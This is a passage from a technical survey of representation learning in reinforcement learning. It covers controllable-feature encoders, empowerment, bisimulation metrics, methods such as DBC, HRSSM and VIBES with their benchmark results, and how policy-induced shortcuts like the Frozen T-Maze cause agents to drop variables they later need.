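The cube task turned out to be a poor test of perception. Its controller accepts target positions for the gripper, so the agent needs only the code of the goal image. The success rate didn't change when the researchers moved the camera so the robot was out of view. They therefore added a task in which the agent has to infer the arm's joint angles from the image. With 16 rectangles and a tolerance of 3 centimetres, CF-JEPA succeeded in 53% of trials, SMWM in 38% and LeWM in 36%.

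CF-JEPA assumes that nothing uncontrollable affects the controllable part, which Byrd and colleagues note would be false if a person worked beside the robot. The earlier *Disentangled (Un)Controllable Features* (Kooi, Hoogendoorn and Francois-Lavet, 2022) allows for such effects. It also splits the code in two, but its model predicts the next controllable part from both. In the paper's mazes, the agent can't move the walls, but predicting where the agent will end up requires knowing where the walls are. With four mazes, two numbers in the code tracked the agent's position and a third recorded which maze it was in.

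### Testing which variables respond to actions

All these encoders learn from recorded behaviour, which can be misleading when the policy and a distractor share a cause. *Discovering What You Can Control* gives an example. Suppose a hidden signal with variance 1 drives both the agent's actions and a distractor, and each copies the signal with added noise of variance 0.1. The action also sets a real state variable, with added noise of variance 1. If everything is normally distributed, the action shares about 1.26 bits with the distractor and only 0.54 bits with the variable it controls. A method that ranks variables by mutual information would therefore choose the distractor.

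The paper's remedy, interventional boundary discovery, breaks the link by choosing actions at random. It makes 80 runs of 200 steps with a simple wave-like policy and another 80 with uniformly random actions, 32,000 steps in total. In each run, it calculates the average change in every observation variable over 1, 5 and 10 steps. It then tests statistically whether these averages differ between the two sets of runs, correcting for testing many variables. The agent keeps the variables whose averages differ and sets the rest to zero before learning a policy.

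The study added up to 100 distractors to simulated control tasks, some of them designed to mimic real state variables. In the hardest version of a task where an arm reaches for a target, soft actor-critic had a return of 8 with all the inputs, 907 with the mask, and 925 with only the true state variables. On a running task, the returns were 63 with all the inputs, 436 with the mask, and 472 with the true variables. Masking didn't help on a walking task with a moderate number of distractors, where the agent scored 902 with all the inputs and 792 with the mask. The masked agent matched the one given the true variables in 11 of 12 settings.

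The test works on separate variables, so it can't be applied directly to camera pixels. The same pixel may show the robot at one moment and the television at the next. The test also removes any variable the agent doesn't affect, even one it may need, such as the state of a traffic light.

### Empowerment and variables that affect what the agent controls

Random actions can take a very long time to reach every state, as the maze with resets showed. Bastankhah, Broderick and Eysenbach (2026), in *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control*, study agents that choose their own data by maximising empowerment, which is

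max I( skill ; later state | starting state )

A skill is one of a set of policies, and the maximum is over how often the agent uses each. If a robot can reliably go to any of four rooms, its empowerment is 2 bits, because the room it ends up in reveals which of four skills it used. The film on the television doesn't increase empowerment, because no skill can change it.

To estimate this quantity, such agents train a network to predict the skill from separate encodings of the starting state and the later state. The encoding of the starting state depends on what the agent can do next, and the encoding of the later state depends on how the agent could have got there. Suppose a robot stands beside a door that is equally likely to be locked or open. The later-state encoder can merge the two cases because the robot reached them in the same way, but the starting-state encoder must separate them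 because an open door gives the robot more options.

Bastankhah and colleagues divide the state into y, which the agent controls, w, which it doesn't control but which affects y, and e, which it doesn't control and which doesn't affect y:

p(y'|y,w,a) p(w'|w) p(e'|e)

They prove that an agent can maximise empowerment using only skills that ignore e. The later value of e contains no information about which skill the agent chose, and reacting to e can't increase the variety of outcomes in y and w.

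Other solutions may still depend on e. Suppose a robot can turn left or right, and the television shows one of two channels. "Always left" and "always right" are two distinguishable skills. So are "left on channel 1, right on channel 2" and its reverse, because the starting channel and the final position together reveal the skill. Both pairs yield 1 bit of information.

Bastankhah and colleagues therefore add two minimality assumptions. The encoders must merge any two states that lead to the same guesses about the skill, and among policies with the same outcomes, the agent must use the one whose actions carry the least information about the state. They conclude that both encoders ignore e, provided the noise can eventually move from any value to any other. But the second assumption, as they define it, compares only policies that have the same outcomes from every starting state. It doesn't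 exclude the channel-dependent skills, because their outcomes differ from those of the constant skills on one of the two channels. The proof that a solution ignoring e exists doesn't depend on this assumption.

In the experiments, which added noise to a point moving through a maze, a four-legged robot and images of a kitchen, the codes ignored the noise without any explicit penalty. Changing a relevant variable altered the code at least about 1,000 times as much as changing a noise variable. In the maze, encoders trained with noise that was independent at every step still ignored noise that was correlated over time during testing, which is direct evidence of robustness to one kind of distractor shift.

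The proof groups w with y as part of what the agent may need, so the result about ignoring noise covers only e. A gate that opens and closes on a timer belongs in w because it determines where the robot can go. A traffic light that never physically stops the car affects only the reward, so it belongs in e, and the encoders drop it along with the film.

The encoders can keep w, but they aren't guaranteed to. Bastankhah and colleagues show that in some environments the two encoders together miss something that affects control. They prove that the second encoder separates all values of y and w if these variables move deterministically and, for any two combinations of values, some starting state leads to both in exactly n steps. But if w moves deterministically and the agent can't influence it, each starting state leads to only one value of w after n steps, so two states with different values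 of w never meet the condition. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover the gate on a timer, because the gate's position after n steps is the same every time the agent begins from a given starting state. Round trips caused the same difficulty for AC-State.

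## Grouping states by their future behaviour: from bisimulation metrics to VIBES

An encoder that learns to recover actions can discard information about a traffic light, because the driver's actions don't affect the light. Bisimulation, the condition behind model-sufficiency, avoids this problem by comparing states only by their rewards and the states they lead to.

A grouping of states is a bisimulation if any two states s and t in the same group satisfy two conditions for every action a and every group G:

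- r(s,a) = r(t,a)
- Σ_s'∈G p(s'|s,a) = Σ_s'∈G p(s'|t,a)

The second condition compares the probability of entering a group, not of reaching each state in it. This lets an encoder ignore a distractor that keeps changing.

### The coarsest grouping of four states

Suppose the charging robot is either at the dock or away from it, and the television shows channel 1 or channel 2. The action "wait" leaves the robot where it is, and "go" takes it to the other place with probability 0.9. The robot earns a reward of 1 for each step it begins at the dock. Whatever the robot does, the television changes channel with probability 0.3 at each step.

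The table gives the odds of each next state after "go" for a robot that is away from the dock.

| Current state | Away, channel 1 | Away, channel 2 | Dock, channel 1 | Dock, channel 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Away, channel 1 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.63 | 0.27 |
| Away, channel 2 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.63 |

We can find the coarsest bisimulation by starting with all four states in one group and splitting it only where the conditions require. The rewards differ between the dock and the rest of the room, so the first split gives an "away" group and a "dock" group. In both rows of the table, the robot reaches the dock group with probability 0.9 and stays in the away group with probability 0.1. The other cases also agree, so no further split is necessary. The coarsest bisimulation therefore has two groups, and states that differ only in the channel are in the same group.

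In a larger room, the procedure would take more rounds. A cell two steps from the dock gives the same reward as a cell three steps away, so the procedure can separate them only after an earlier round has separated the cells they lead to.

Keeping all four states separate is also a bisimulation, since each state matches itself. An encoder that records the channel therefore meets the definition as well as one that ignores it. No intermediate grouping is a bisimulation in this example. Merging only the two away states, for instance, would fail because they have different odds of reaching "dock, channel 1". Every bisimulation gives a sufficient representation, but only the coarsest gives a minimal one.

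### Distances instead of groups

Exact groupings are fragile because a tiny difference in behaviour can split a group. Suppose glare from channel 2 lowers the success rate of "go" in the away position from 0.9 to 0.899. The two away states no longer match, so they need separate groups. The two dock states then need separate groups too, because they lead to different away states, and the number of groups doubles.

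In 2004, Ferns, Panangaden and Precup proposed measuring how different two states are instead. Luo, Ni and colleagues, who compare modern versions of this idea in *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning*, give the bisimulation metric as

d(s,t) = max over a of [ |r(s,a) − r(t,a)| + γ W_d( p(·|s,a), p(·|t,a) ) ]

Here W_d is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance d between paired next states of s and t, over all pairings consistent with their probabilities. Because d appears on both sides of the formula, the calculation starts with every distance at zero and applies the formula repeatedly until the values settle.

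Without the glare, the two away states have distance 0 because they give the same reward and we can pair each outcome of one with an outcome of the other where the robot ends up in the same place. Luo and colleagues prove that, in general, states that differ only in irrelevant variables have distance 0. With the glare and γ = 0.9, the distance between the away states is about 0.01, so an encoder can treat them as almost the same.

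The distance D between "away" and "dock" is 10. A robot that always waits stays where it is, so D = 1 + 0.9D. But the best achievable values of the two places are 8.9 and 10, which differ by only 1.1. The metric is much larger because it takes the maximum over all actions, including bad ones such as waiting away from the dock.

Most recent methods therefore average over the actions of the agent's current policy. Under the best policy, a robot that is away reaches the dock nine times out of ten, so D = 1 + 0.9 × 0.1 × D and the distance is 1.1, the same as the difference in value. This version is also easier to compute when there are infinitely many actions.

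However, the policy-dependent metric removes distractors only if the policy doesn't depend on them, and even an optimal policy may. Suppose one action earns a reward of 0.9 now and another earns 1 on the next step. With γ = 0.9, both are worth 0.9, so a robot that takes the first action on channel 1 and the second on channel 2 is optimal. But the immediate rewards differ by 0.9 and the later ones by another 0.9 after discounting, so the metric puts the two channels 1.8 apart. An encoder that matched this distance would have to record the channel.

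### Deep Bisimulation for Control

Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, brought these metrics to camera images with a method called Deep Bisimulation for Control (DBC). It draws pairs of observations from the agent's stored experience and adjusts the encoder φ to minimise

( ‖φ(o₁) − φ(o₂)‖ − |r₁ − r₂| − γ W( m(·|φ(o₁),a₁), m(·|φ(o₂),a₂) ) )²

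The model m predicts the next code as a normal distribution. The Wasserstein distance in its usual form is expensive to compute, so DBC uses a variant that has a simple formula for normal distributions with means μ and standard deviations σ:

W = √( ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + ‖σ₁ − σ₂‖² )

Zhang and colleagues reported that DBC ignored moving distractors and natural videos behind simulated robots, and matched or exceeded the best returns at the time. They also reported that it learned to ignore clouds, weather and the time of day in a highway driving task.

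If every stored reward is zero, an encoder can bring this loss to zero by giving all images the same code. In a task where the robot gets no reward until it reaches the dock, DBC's metric therefore doesn't train the encoder to record the robot's position before the first success. DBC also trains the encoder to predict the reward and the next code, but both are also easy to predict when the code is constant.

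Sampled rewards cause a different error. Suppose the robot is in the same position in two images, and its policy is equally likely to choose an action that earns 0 or one that earns 1. The expected rewards are equal, so the reward term should be 0. But the two sampled rewards differ by 1 half the time, so the reward term in the loss averages 0.5. A later method, RAP, corrects for this by estimating the variance of the rewards.

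Luo and colleagues list further gaps between theory and practice. The stored rewards come from older policies, although the metric is defined for the current one, and the predictions of m contain errors. The loss also uses the distance between codes to measure how far apart the predicted next states are, whereas the definition uses the bisimulation distance. These distances are equal once the codes match the metric exactly, but not at the start of training.

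### Which component removes the noise?

These gaps make it hard to predict how much a metric loss helps, and most methods that use one also include other losses. Luo and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of the metric loss by comparing five metric-based methods, including DBC and RAP, with two baselines. The baselines were soft actor-critic and DeepMDP, which adds losses for predicting the reward and the next code but has no metric. The 370 configurations covered 20 tasks with numerical observations and 14 with images, under many kinds of noise. They ran 12 seeds (repetitions with different random starting conditions) for each numerical task and five for each image task.

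Besides returns, they measured a denoising factor:

DF = (N − P) / (N + P)

P is the average distance between the codes of two observations that share the same relevant state but have different noise. N is the average distance between the codes of two observations drawn at random. If the noise is a changing background, with P = 1 and N = 3, the factor is 0.5. An encoder that ignores noise completely has a factor of 1.

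The factor measures invariance, not sufficiency. In the catcher game, an encoder that records the paddle but not the fruit also scores 1, because noise never changes its code and randomly chosen observations usually have different paddle positions. A high factor is useful evidence only alongside good returns.

DBC came last in both kinds of task. A method called SimSR did best on most numerical tasks and RAP on most image tasks, but the two baselines were often competitive. Further tests suggested that SimSR did well largely because of self-prediction and normalisation (rescaling each code to a standard size), neither of which requires a metric. Adding a common form of normalisation to DeepMDP brought it roughly level with SimSR, as these average returns show.

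| Task | DeepMDP | DeepMDP with normalisation | SimSR | DBC with normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, run | 348 | 776 | 761 | 343 |
| Four-legged robot, run | 381 | 891 | 847 | 291 |
| Finger, turn (hard) | 168 | 926 | 885 | 96 |

SimSR normalises every code to length 1, so its distance measure can't exceed 2. If the expected rewards in two states differ by 3, the metric puts the states at least 3 apart, which no pair of codes can match. SimSR's good results therefore can't depend on matching the metric exactly. RAP's distance adds a term for the lengths of the codes to a term for the angle between them, and the published settings multiply the angle by one millionth. Luo and colleagues note that this almost disables the metric learning.

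The most direct test trained a separate encoder on the metric loss alone, while a soft actor-critic agent with its own encoder collected the data. The encoder trained on the metric loss filtered out some noise, but one trained on self-prediction alone filtered out more. Adding a metric loss to self-prediction generally didn't improve the denoising factor. Self-prediction, or predicting the next code, is one half of model-sufficiency, so these results suggest that it is better to aim for sufficiency directly than to estimate distances.

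The same study tested policies on new backgrounds. Returns fell only slightly with new greyscale videos, even for soft actor-critic, and fell more with colour videos. All the methods performed poorly when each agent trained with one still picture as the background and was tested with another, because the training data contained no background variation for the agent to learn to ignore.

### HRSSM: adding masks to the metric

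*Learning Latent Dynamic Robust Representations for World Models*, by Sun, Zang and colleagues, combines a metric loss with masking in a world model called HRSSM. HRSSM builds on DreamerV3, a later version of Dreamer, but doesn't reconstruct the image. It hides random blocks of the video, each covering part of the picture for several frames, and trains the encoder to give the masked video nearly the same code as the original. The metric loss makes the distance between two codes match the difference in reward plus the discounted distance between the predicted next codes, much as in DBC.

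Sun and colleagues argue that neither loss is enough alone. Random masks can hide something the task requires. They suspect this happened when HRSSM did slightly worse than two other methods on a task where a cart swings up a thin pole. The metric loss depends on the world model's predictions, and a model that has absorbed unpredictable noise may not filter it out. The two losses may compensate for each other's failures, but the argument doesn't prove that they will.

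### VIBES: a model against an adversary

*Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation*, by Freed, Singh and colleagues, abandons distances. Its method, VIBES, trains a world model by checking whether the code has lost anything from the history that would help to predict the next code or the reward. The encoder computes a code z_t from all the observations and actions so far, and training maximises

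E[ Σ_t log m(z_t|z_t−1,a_t−1) − log h(z_t|history) + log q(r_t|z_t,a_t) ]

The dynamics model m predicts the next code from the last code and action. The adversary h predicts the same code from all earlier observations and actions. The reward model q predicts the reward from the current code. The policy then learns from sequences that the world model generates, as in Dreamer.

Suppose the robot rolls steadily to the left or to the right, and the code records its position but not its direction. The dynamics model then has to assign a probability of one half to each of two next positions. The adversary takes the last two images as input, which show the direction, so it predicts the next position with certainty. The gap is 1 bit per step. The encoder can close it by recording the direction. It could also do so by dropping the position, but then the reward model would do worse if the reward depends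 on where the robot is.

Training works only if the adversary stays close to its best possible predictions as the encoder changes. Freed and colleagues alternate between updating the world model with the adversary frozen and updating the adversary with a higher learning rate than the encoder's. On a running task, the gap between the adversary and the dynamics model shrank by a factor of about 15 during training. The dynamics model caught up even though the adversary was also improving.

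### What the objective measures

Freed and colleagues prove that, if the adversary is optimal, the objective equals

C − Δ − M

where C doesn't depend on the encoder or the models. The sufficiency violation Δ is the information that the code has lost:

Δ = Σ_t [ I(z_t; history | z_t−1,a_t−1) + I(r_t; history | z_t,a_t) ]

M is the model error, which measures how far the dynamics and reward models are from the best predictions that the code allows.

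The proof uses the same step for next codes and rewards. Let Y be the quantity to predict, H the history and Z the code together with the action. Adding and subtracting log p(Y|Z) gives

E[ log p(Y|H) − log m(Y|Z) ] = E[ log p(Y|H) − log p(Y|Z) ] + E[ log p(Y|Z) − log m(Y|Z) ]

The first average on the right is I(Y;H|Z), the information about Y that is in the history but not in the code. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the best prediction from the code and the model's prediction. For the rolling robot, Δ is 1 bit per step, and M is zero if the dynamics model gives each position a probability of one half.

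If some encoder and models can make both Δ and M zero, then every encoder that maximises the objective also makes them zero. Freed and colleagues prove that such an encoder groups histories into a bisimulation, provided the training data cover every history and action.

Their encoder can't quite reach zero. It maps each history to a vector of 50 numbers with length 1, then adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each number. The result is the code. Any history can produce any code, so no code identifies the reward with complete certainty. The effect can be tiny. For example, if two histories have vectors 0.1 apart before the noise is added, the noise has to move a code by five standard deviations to cross the midpoint, which happens about three times in ten million.

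### What removes the distractors?

An encoder can score perfectly on this objective without discarding anything irrelevant. The paper says of its two theorems that "neither result implies that distractors are discarded", because an encoder that keeps the whole history is also sufficient. In the four-state example, the grouping with four groups and the one with two score equally on the objective.

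The VIBES objective is even more permissive than robust predictable control, which penalised the agent by about 10 bits for recording one of 1,000 random frames. In VIBES, neither the dynamics model nor the adversary can predict a random frame, so both lose about 10 bits and the difference between their losses is zero. Recording a film adds no penalty either, because both can predict it. The adversary helps when a relevant variable is unpredictable, such as the lamp whose random colour decides which button earns a point, because it removes the 1-bit penalty that the agent would otherwise receive at every step for recording the colour.

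Freed and colleagues leave the removal of distractors to the limited capacity of the code, and note that their theory doesn't formalise this part. The standard formula for a noisy channel gives a rough upper limit for 50 numbers with total power 1 and noise variance 0.0001:

25 × log₂( 1 + 1/(50 × 0.0001) ) ≈ 191 bits per step

Recording which of 1,000 frames is on the screen takes only about 10 of these bits. The policy also receives a recurrent summary of earlier codes, so information can accumulate over several steps. The limit alone therefore can't force the codes to exclude information about a small set of familiar backgrounds.

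It can still make information about the robot and the background compete for the vector's length. If the encoder devotes half of the vector's squared length to the background, the part that describes the robot shrinks by about 30%, and the same noise then blurs it more. An encoder that records nothing about the background can separate the relevant states more clearly. This favours encoders that drop distractors, but experiments are needed to show whether trained encoders do so.

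### Tests with new background videos

The Distracting Control Suite modifies simulated control tasks by playing videos behind the robot, changing the robot's colour, and moving the camera. Freed and colleagues combined all three changes at the easiest difficulty. They trained with four videos and tested with four others, so the scores measure performance with unfamiliar backgrounds.

The table gives mean returns over six tasks after 500,000 steps, with 95% confidence intervals. CoRe trains its codes to match the model's predictions and to differ from other codes. The reconstruction version keeps VIBES's architecture but learns to reconstruct the image, as Dreamer does.

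| Method | Mean return | Seeds |
|---|---|---|
| VIBES | 701 ± 29 | 5 |
| VIBES without the adversary | 606 ± 27 | 5 |
| HRSSM | 599 ± 58 | 5 |
| CoRe (scores from an earlier paper) | 586 ± 38 | 10 |
| Reconstruction version of VIBES | 417 ± 49 | 5 |
| DreamerV3 | 277 ± 10 | 5 |
| DBC | 68 ± 12 | 5 |

VIBES's overall mean score was significantly higher than HRSSM's in statistical terms, but the difference was significant on only one of the six individual tasks. On that task, Reacher-easy, an arm has to reach a randomly placed target, and VIBES scored 930 to HRSSM's 598. On the other five tasks, VIBES averaged about 655 and HRSSM about 599. CoRe did significantly better than VIBES at making a simulated walker walk, scoring 744 to VIBES's 574.

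Freed and colleagues suggest that many methods did badly on Reacher-easy because their codes emphasise what the agent's actions influence. The arm can't move the target, just as the paddle can't move the fruit in the catcher game. VIBES has to record the target because the reward depends on it. The version without the adversary scored 925 on this task, so the reward model probably accounts for VIBES's success. The adversary helped more clearly on the ball-catching and running tasks.

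The large-scale study is another reason for caution about which component of VIBES matters. Normalisation alone made a large difference in that study, and VIBES's codes have a fixed length. The reconstruction version's codes do too, and it scored 417 against DreamerV3's 277, although the two also differ in other ways. VIBES and its reconstruction version share an architecture, so comparing them gives better evidence for the new objective than comparing VIBES with DreamerV3.

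DBC's score of 68 conflicts sharply with the original claims for it. This benchmark is harder than one that changes only the background, because it also changes the camera and the robot's colour. But DBC also came last in the large-scale study, where only the background changed in the image tasks, so the moving camera can't fully explain the result.

To see what the codes represented, Freed and colleagues rendered ten Reacher-easy episodes with ten backgrounds each. The codes changed with the arm and the target but hardly at all with the background. The researchers also looked up the nearest neighbours of 20 codes among those from other episodes. Some neighbours showed the same arrangement of arm and target rotated about the centre. The best actions are the same after such a rotation, so the encoder had gone beyond removing the background and merged physically different states that require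 the same behaviour, as the coarsest bisimulation would.

### A tie on familiar scenes

A second benchmark, Realistic ManiSkill, places a robot arm in front of photographs of real indoor scenes. Each episode uses one of 88 scenes throughout. Freed and colleagues trained each method with six seeds. They then took codes from VIBES and the larger version of DreamerV3, found each code's five nearest neighbours from other episodes, and counted how many came from the same scene.

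| | VIBES | DreamerV3, larger | DreamerV3, smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned parameters | 3.3 million | 10.5 million | 0.7 million |
| Return, lifting a cube | 562 ± 69 | 607 ± 10 | 435 ± 87 |
| Return, turning a tap | 757 ± 76 | 851 ± 70 | 105 ± 27 |
| Neighbours with the same scene, cube | 8.0% ± 3.3 | 40.9% ± 7.1 | not reported |
| Neighbours with the same scene, tap | 5.6% ± 2.4 | 41.0% ± 7.1 | not reported |

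If the background had no influence on the codes, about 1 neighbour in 88, or 1.1%, would share the scene. VIBES's codes still depend on the background a little and DreamerV3's depend on it heavily, but DreamerV3's returns were slightly higher on both tasks. The differences in returns are not statistically significant (p = 0.25 for the cube and 0.11 for the tap), though this does not prove that the methods are equally good. DreamerV3 also had about 203,000 interactions with the environment, compared with 100,000 for VIBES.

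An agent can therefore act well with a representation that is far from minimal. Freed and colleagues suggest that VIBES needs fewer parameters because it doesn't use them on the background. The poor results of the smaller DreamerV3 fit this explanation, but that model is much smaller than VIBES, and the comparison didn't include a DreamerV3 of equal size.

DreamerV3's success also depends on how researchers run it. It scored only 138 on the tap in Sun and colleagues' earlier comparison, which used an unofficial implementation, whereas Freed and colleagues used the official one. A new method's lead over a baseline can depend as much on the baseline's implementation as on the new method.

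Training and evaluation drew scenes from the same 88 photographs, so the tie does not measure robustness to a distractor shift. Episodes last 100 actions, so each scene appeared about 23 times during DreamerV3's training. DreamerV3 could learn what to do in each scene, as the lookup table trained on all eight backgrounds could.

Results might differ in unfamiliar scenes. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes a theorem about agents that train on a limited set of levels L and then face the full range. The average value on the training levels exceeds the average over all levels by at most

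√( (2D²/|L|) × I(Z_A;L) )

where |L| is the number of training levels, values lie between −D/2 and D/2, and Z_A is the representation that the policy uses. With the same information and range of values, increasing the number of training levels from 4 to 88 makes the bound about 4.7 times smaller. This supports both compressing the representation and adding variety to the training data.

For the theorem to hold, I(Z_A;L) must count how the learned encoder depends on which levels it trained on, as well as the information its codes contain about the level being played. The earlier encoder that worked only on its four training backgrounds produced codes with no information about which of the four was present, yet it was no better than chance on new backgrounds. Counting neighbours with the same scene doesn't measure the encoder's dependence on its training levels, so VIBES's low percentages are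 encouraging but don't guarantee robustness in a new room.

The Distracting Control Suite uses new backgrounds in testing, and DreamerV3 did far worse than VIBES there. But the published comparison gives returns only on the test videos. DreamerV3 may have scored low because it failed when the videos changed, or because it never learned the tasks well amid so much visual change. Training both methods on half of the 88 ManiSkill scenes and testing them on both halves would distinguish between these explanations, because DreamerV3 clearly can learn those tasks.

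## The Frozen T-Maze: when compression discards what the agent will need

The encoders that lost the fruit or the traffic light had objectives that didn't require them to keep those variables. The problem is harder to detect when a representation is sufficient and minimal on all the data the agent collects but lacks a variable the agent will need later.

Suppose the charging dock is equally likely to be on the left or the right of the room. In every training episode, the wall is blue when the dock is on the left and yellow when it is on the right. The camera shows both the dock and the wall. After training, someone paints the walls at random. As in the example with eight backgrounds, the policy is a lookup table that guesses when given a code that did not appear in training.

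| The code keeps | I(Z;O) in training | Success in training | Success with random walls |
|---|---|---|---|
| the dock's side | 1 bit | 100% | 100% |
| the wall's colour | 1 bit | 100% | 50% |
| both | 1 bit | 100% | 75% |

All three codes contain 1 bit, because the two variables always agree in training. An information bottleneck therefore gives them the same score, and minimality gives no reason to prefer one. The bound on nuisances doesn't help either, since it covers only distractors that are independent of the target.

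Something other than the bit count must then decide which variable the encoder keeps. Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, trained image classifiers on simple figures whose colour, shape, size and orientation each identified the label perfectly, then tested them on figures where these cues disagreed. All three network types followed colour almost without exception. Two of them matched the other cues only a third of the time, which is chance with three labels. The researchers argue that more parameter settings implement a cue that is simple to describe than a cue that is more complex. If so, a general preference for simple solutions can favour the proxy.

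The order of preference is less clear in reinforcement learning. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2021) trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time, so colour mattered more than shape. Brown and Young (*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, 2026) trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes and found that shape usually mattered more than colour. They also found that preferences from a first stage of training persisted after a second stage with a different goal, so the outcome can depend on the agent's whole training history.

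An imperfect proxy can still cause failures. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a robot that learned from demonstrations to pull a book off a shelf, either horizontally or, if another book lay on top, vertically. Each movement appeared more often with one background colour. In tests with the background that usually went with horizontal pulling, the robot succeeded only 44% of the time. It often failed by pulling horizontally, which made the upper book fall. Identifying the demonstrations responsible and rebalancing the data raised success to 84%.

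### A proxy that the agent creates

In these examples, the correlation was in the data before the agent learned anything. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) shows that an agent can also create a perfect proxy through its own behaviour.

Their main example is the Frozen T-Maze. The agent first sees a green or purple signal, then moves right along a corridor with an upper and a lower lane, towards a green goal and a purple goal at the far end. The reward is 1 for reaching the goal that matches the signal, −1 for reaching the other, and −0.1 for every step. The agent observes its location at every step but sees the signal only at the start. It can remember past observations.

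An agent that wanders at random has to remember the signal, because its location doesn't indicate which goal is right. Suppose it then learns to take the upper lane after a green signal and the lower lane after a purple one. From the first move onwards, the signal can be inferred from the agent's location. The agent can then forget the colour, follow its lane to the end and still collect the best possible return.

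In a modified maze, an icy patch in the middle of the corridor makes the agent slip from one lane to the other. An agent that remembers the signal can still reach the right goal, but one that relies on its location heads for the wrong one. Such paths were already possible in the original maze, though unusual.

Suau and colleagues call this a failure of out-of-trajectory generalisation. They illustrate it with an office robot that fetches coffee by a direct corridor and visits the printer room only to make copies. When the corridor is blocked, the robot goes for coffee through the printer room and returns with a photocopy instead of coffee.

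### Sufficiency on the states a policy visits

Suau and colleagues explain the failure with two standards of sufficiency. Their encoder selects variables from the agent's history, as in Ma and colleagues' work, but it can select different variables in different states.

- A representation is *Markov* if it is model-sufficient.
- A representation is *π-Markov* if it meets the conditions for model-sufficiency on the states that the policy π visits and the actions that π takes there.
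- *Minimal* has its usual meaning for the Markov standard, and *π-minimal* has the same meaning for the π-Markov standard.

In the maze, the minimal representation consists of the signal and the current location. Under the policy that takes a different lane for each signal, the π-minimal representation after the first move is the location alone.

Their Proposition 1 shows that for any policy π and any minimal representation, there is a π-Markov representation that uses no variables beyond those in the minimal one, and in some cases uses fewer. It needs no additional variables because a representation that meets the conditions everywhere also meets them on the states that π visits. It can sometimes use fewer because a policy that visits fewer states leaves fewer conditions to meet. In the extreme case, the policy never moves and the agent always gets the same reward in the same place, so the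 representation needs no variables.

A related lemma shows that if one policy takes only actions that another might also take, it needs at most the same variables as the other, and sometimes fewer. An agent that explores widely at first and then settles on one route can therefore need less information as it improves.

Compression may also keep the wrong variables. In another of the paper's examples, an agent walks through a grid from a fixed start and can see both its location and a clock. Once it always takes the same route, the time determines the location, so the clock alone is π-Markov, even though no minimal representation of the full problem includes it. Song and colleagues' *Sonic* agents, which earned their full training reward from the scoreboard alone, fit this description.

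### The policy as a confounder

A confounder is a common cause that makes two variables correlate even though neither affects the other in the way the correlation suggests. Here, under the policy, the signal determines the first action, which determines the lane and so the agent's later locations. The final location therefore predicts the reward, but it doesn't determine which goal is correct.

The do-operator from causal inference expresses the difference. Observing that the agent has reached the green goal differs from placing it there:

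- R^π( location = green goal ) = +1
- R^π( do(location = green goal) ) = +1 or −1, depending on the signal

In the first line, the policy has ensured that the signal was green. The second line covers every state with that location, including those the policy never visits. Suau and colleagues call a representation confounded by the policy if the rewards or the probabilities of the next code differ between observing its variables and setting them. They prove that if a π-Markov representation uses only some of the variables in a minimal one, the policy has confounded it.

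Adding an explicit penalty on information can make matters worse. If the agent never leaves its lane, the location determines the signal, so remembering both takes no more bits than remembering the location alone. The penalty then favors neither choice, as with the painted walls. If the agent instead ends up in the other lane in 1% of episodes, remembering the signal as well as the location takes about 0.08 more bits and raises the average reward at the goal from 0.98 to 1. Forgetting the signal is then the better choice whenever the penalty exceeds about 0.25 points per bit. If the agent changed lanes in 10% of episodes, forgetting would be better only above about 0.43 points per bit.

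### What happened in training

Suau and colleagues trained their agents without such a penalty. They used PPO, which updates the policy using only data from the current policy, and regularly tested the agents in mazes with and without ice. Averaged over ten runs, returns in both mazes rose at first. Returns in the original maze then stayed high, while returns on the ice fell as the agents committed to their routes.

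To check that the agents had stopped using the signal, the researchers switched its colour in the stored observations and measured how much the action probabilities changed. Before training, the colour made almost no difference. After 10,000 steps, the agents had learned the right rule, and the colour strongly influenced their actions near the goals, where they have to choose one. That influence then weakened, and by 100,000 steps it had disappeared everywhere except at the start.

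The same pattern appeared in two other small environments:

- **Key2Door.** The agent collects a key at one end of a corridor and opens a door at the other. It can't see whether it has the key, but in training it always has one by the time it nears the door. In the test it starts near the door without the key.
- **Diversion.** The agent sees its column and its row, so nothing is hidden. The best route stays in the top row, and the agent learns to ignore the row number. In the test, a diversion sends it to the bottom row.

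Diversion shows that the problem isn't limited to memory. An agent can also stop using a variable that is in front of it.

### Keeping unusual paths in the data

The remedies that Suau and colleagues tested all widen the range of paths in the training data. One is to train on old experience as well as new. Deep Q-networks (DQN), a form of Q-learning with neural networks, do this by sampling past transitions from a replay buffer. With a buffer of 100,000 transitions, DQN did well on the ice long after it had found the best policy, but with a buffer of 10,000 its performance there declined because the early exploration had dropped out of the buffer.

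Continued exploration also helped. In the standard setting, DQN's share of random actions fell to zero after 20,000 steps. Keeping it at 10% prevented the decline even with the small buffer. PPO kept its performance on the ice when the environment replaced 20% of its actions with random ones. The added randomness helped in Diversion too, but not in Key2Door.

These remedies have drawbacks. Random actions can be dangerous outside a simulator, and enough noise changes which policy is best. The experiments used tiny grid worlds designed to expose the problem, and Suau and colleagues leave open how often it occurs in realistic tasks.

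### Giving habitual actions less weight

*Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025), a later paper on policy-gradient methods such as PPO, suggests that part of the problem lies in how algorithms weight their training samples. These methods raise the probability of an action in proportion to a score, which can be the action value Q(s,a) or the advantage, Q(s,a) minus the average value V of the situation. Both scores lead to the same update on average, but they can have different effects when an agent learns from limited batches of samples.

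Suppose the value estimate uses only a code z, and let p be the probability of a particular state and action among all those that share this code. V(z) is an average over all of them:

V(z) = p Q + (1 − p) Q_other

Here Q is the value of that state and action, and Q_other is the average value of the rest. Subtracting V from Q gives

advantage = (1 − p)( Q − Q_other )

The factor 1 − p shrinks the score of anything the agent does habitually but barely reduces the score of a rare combination of state and action.

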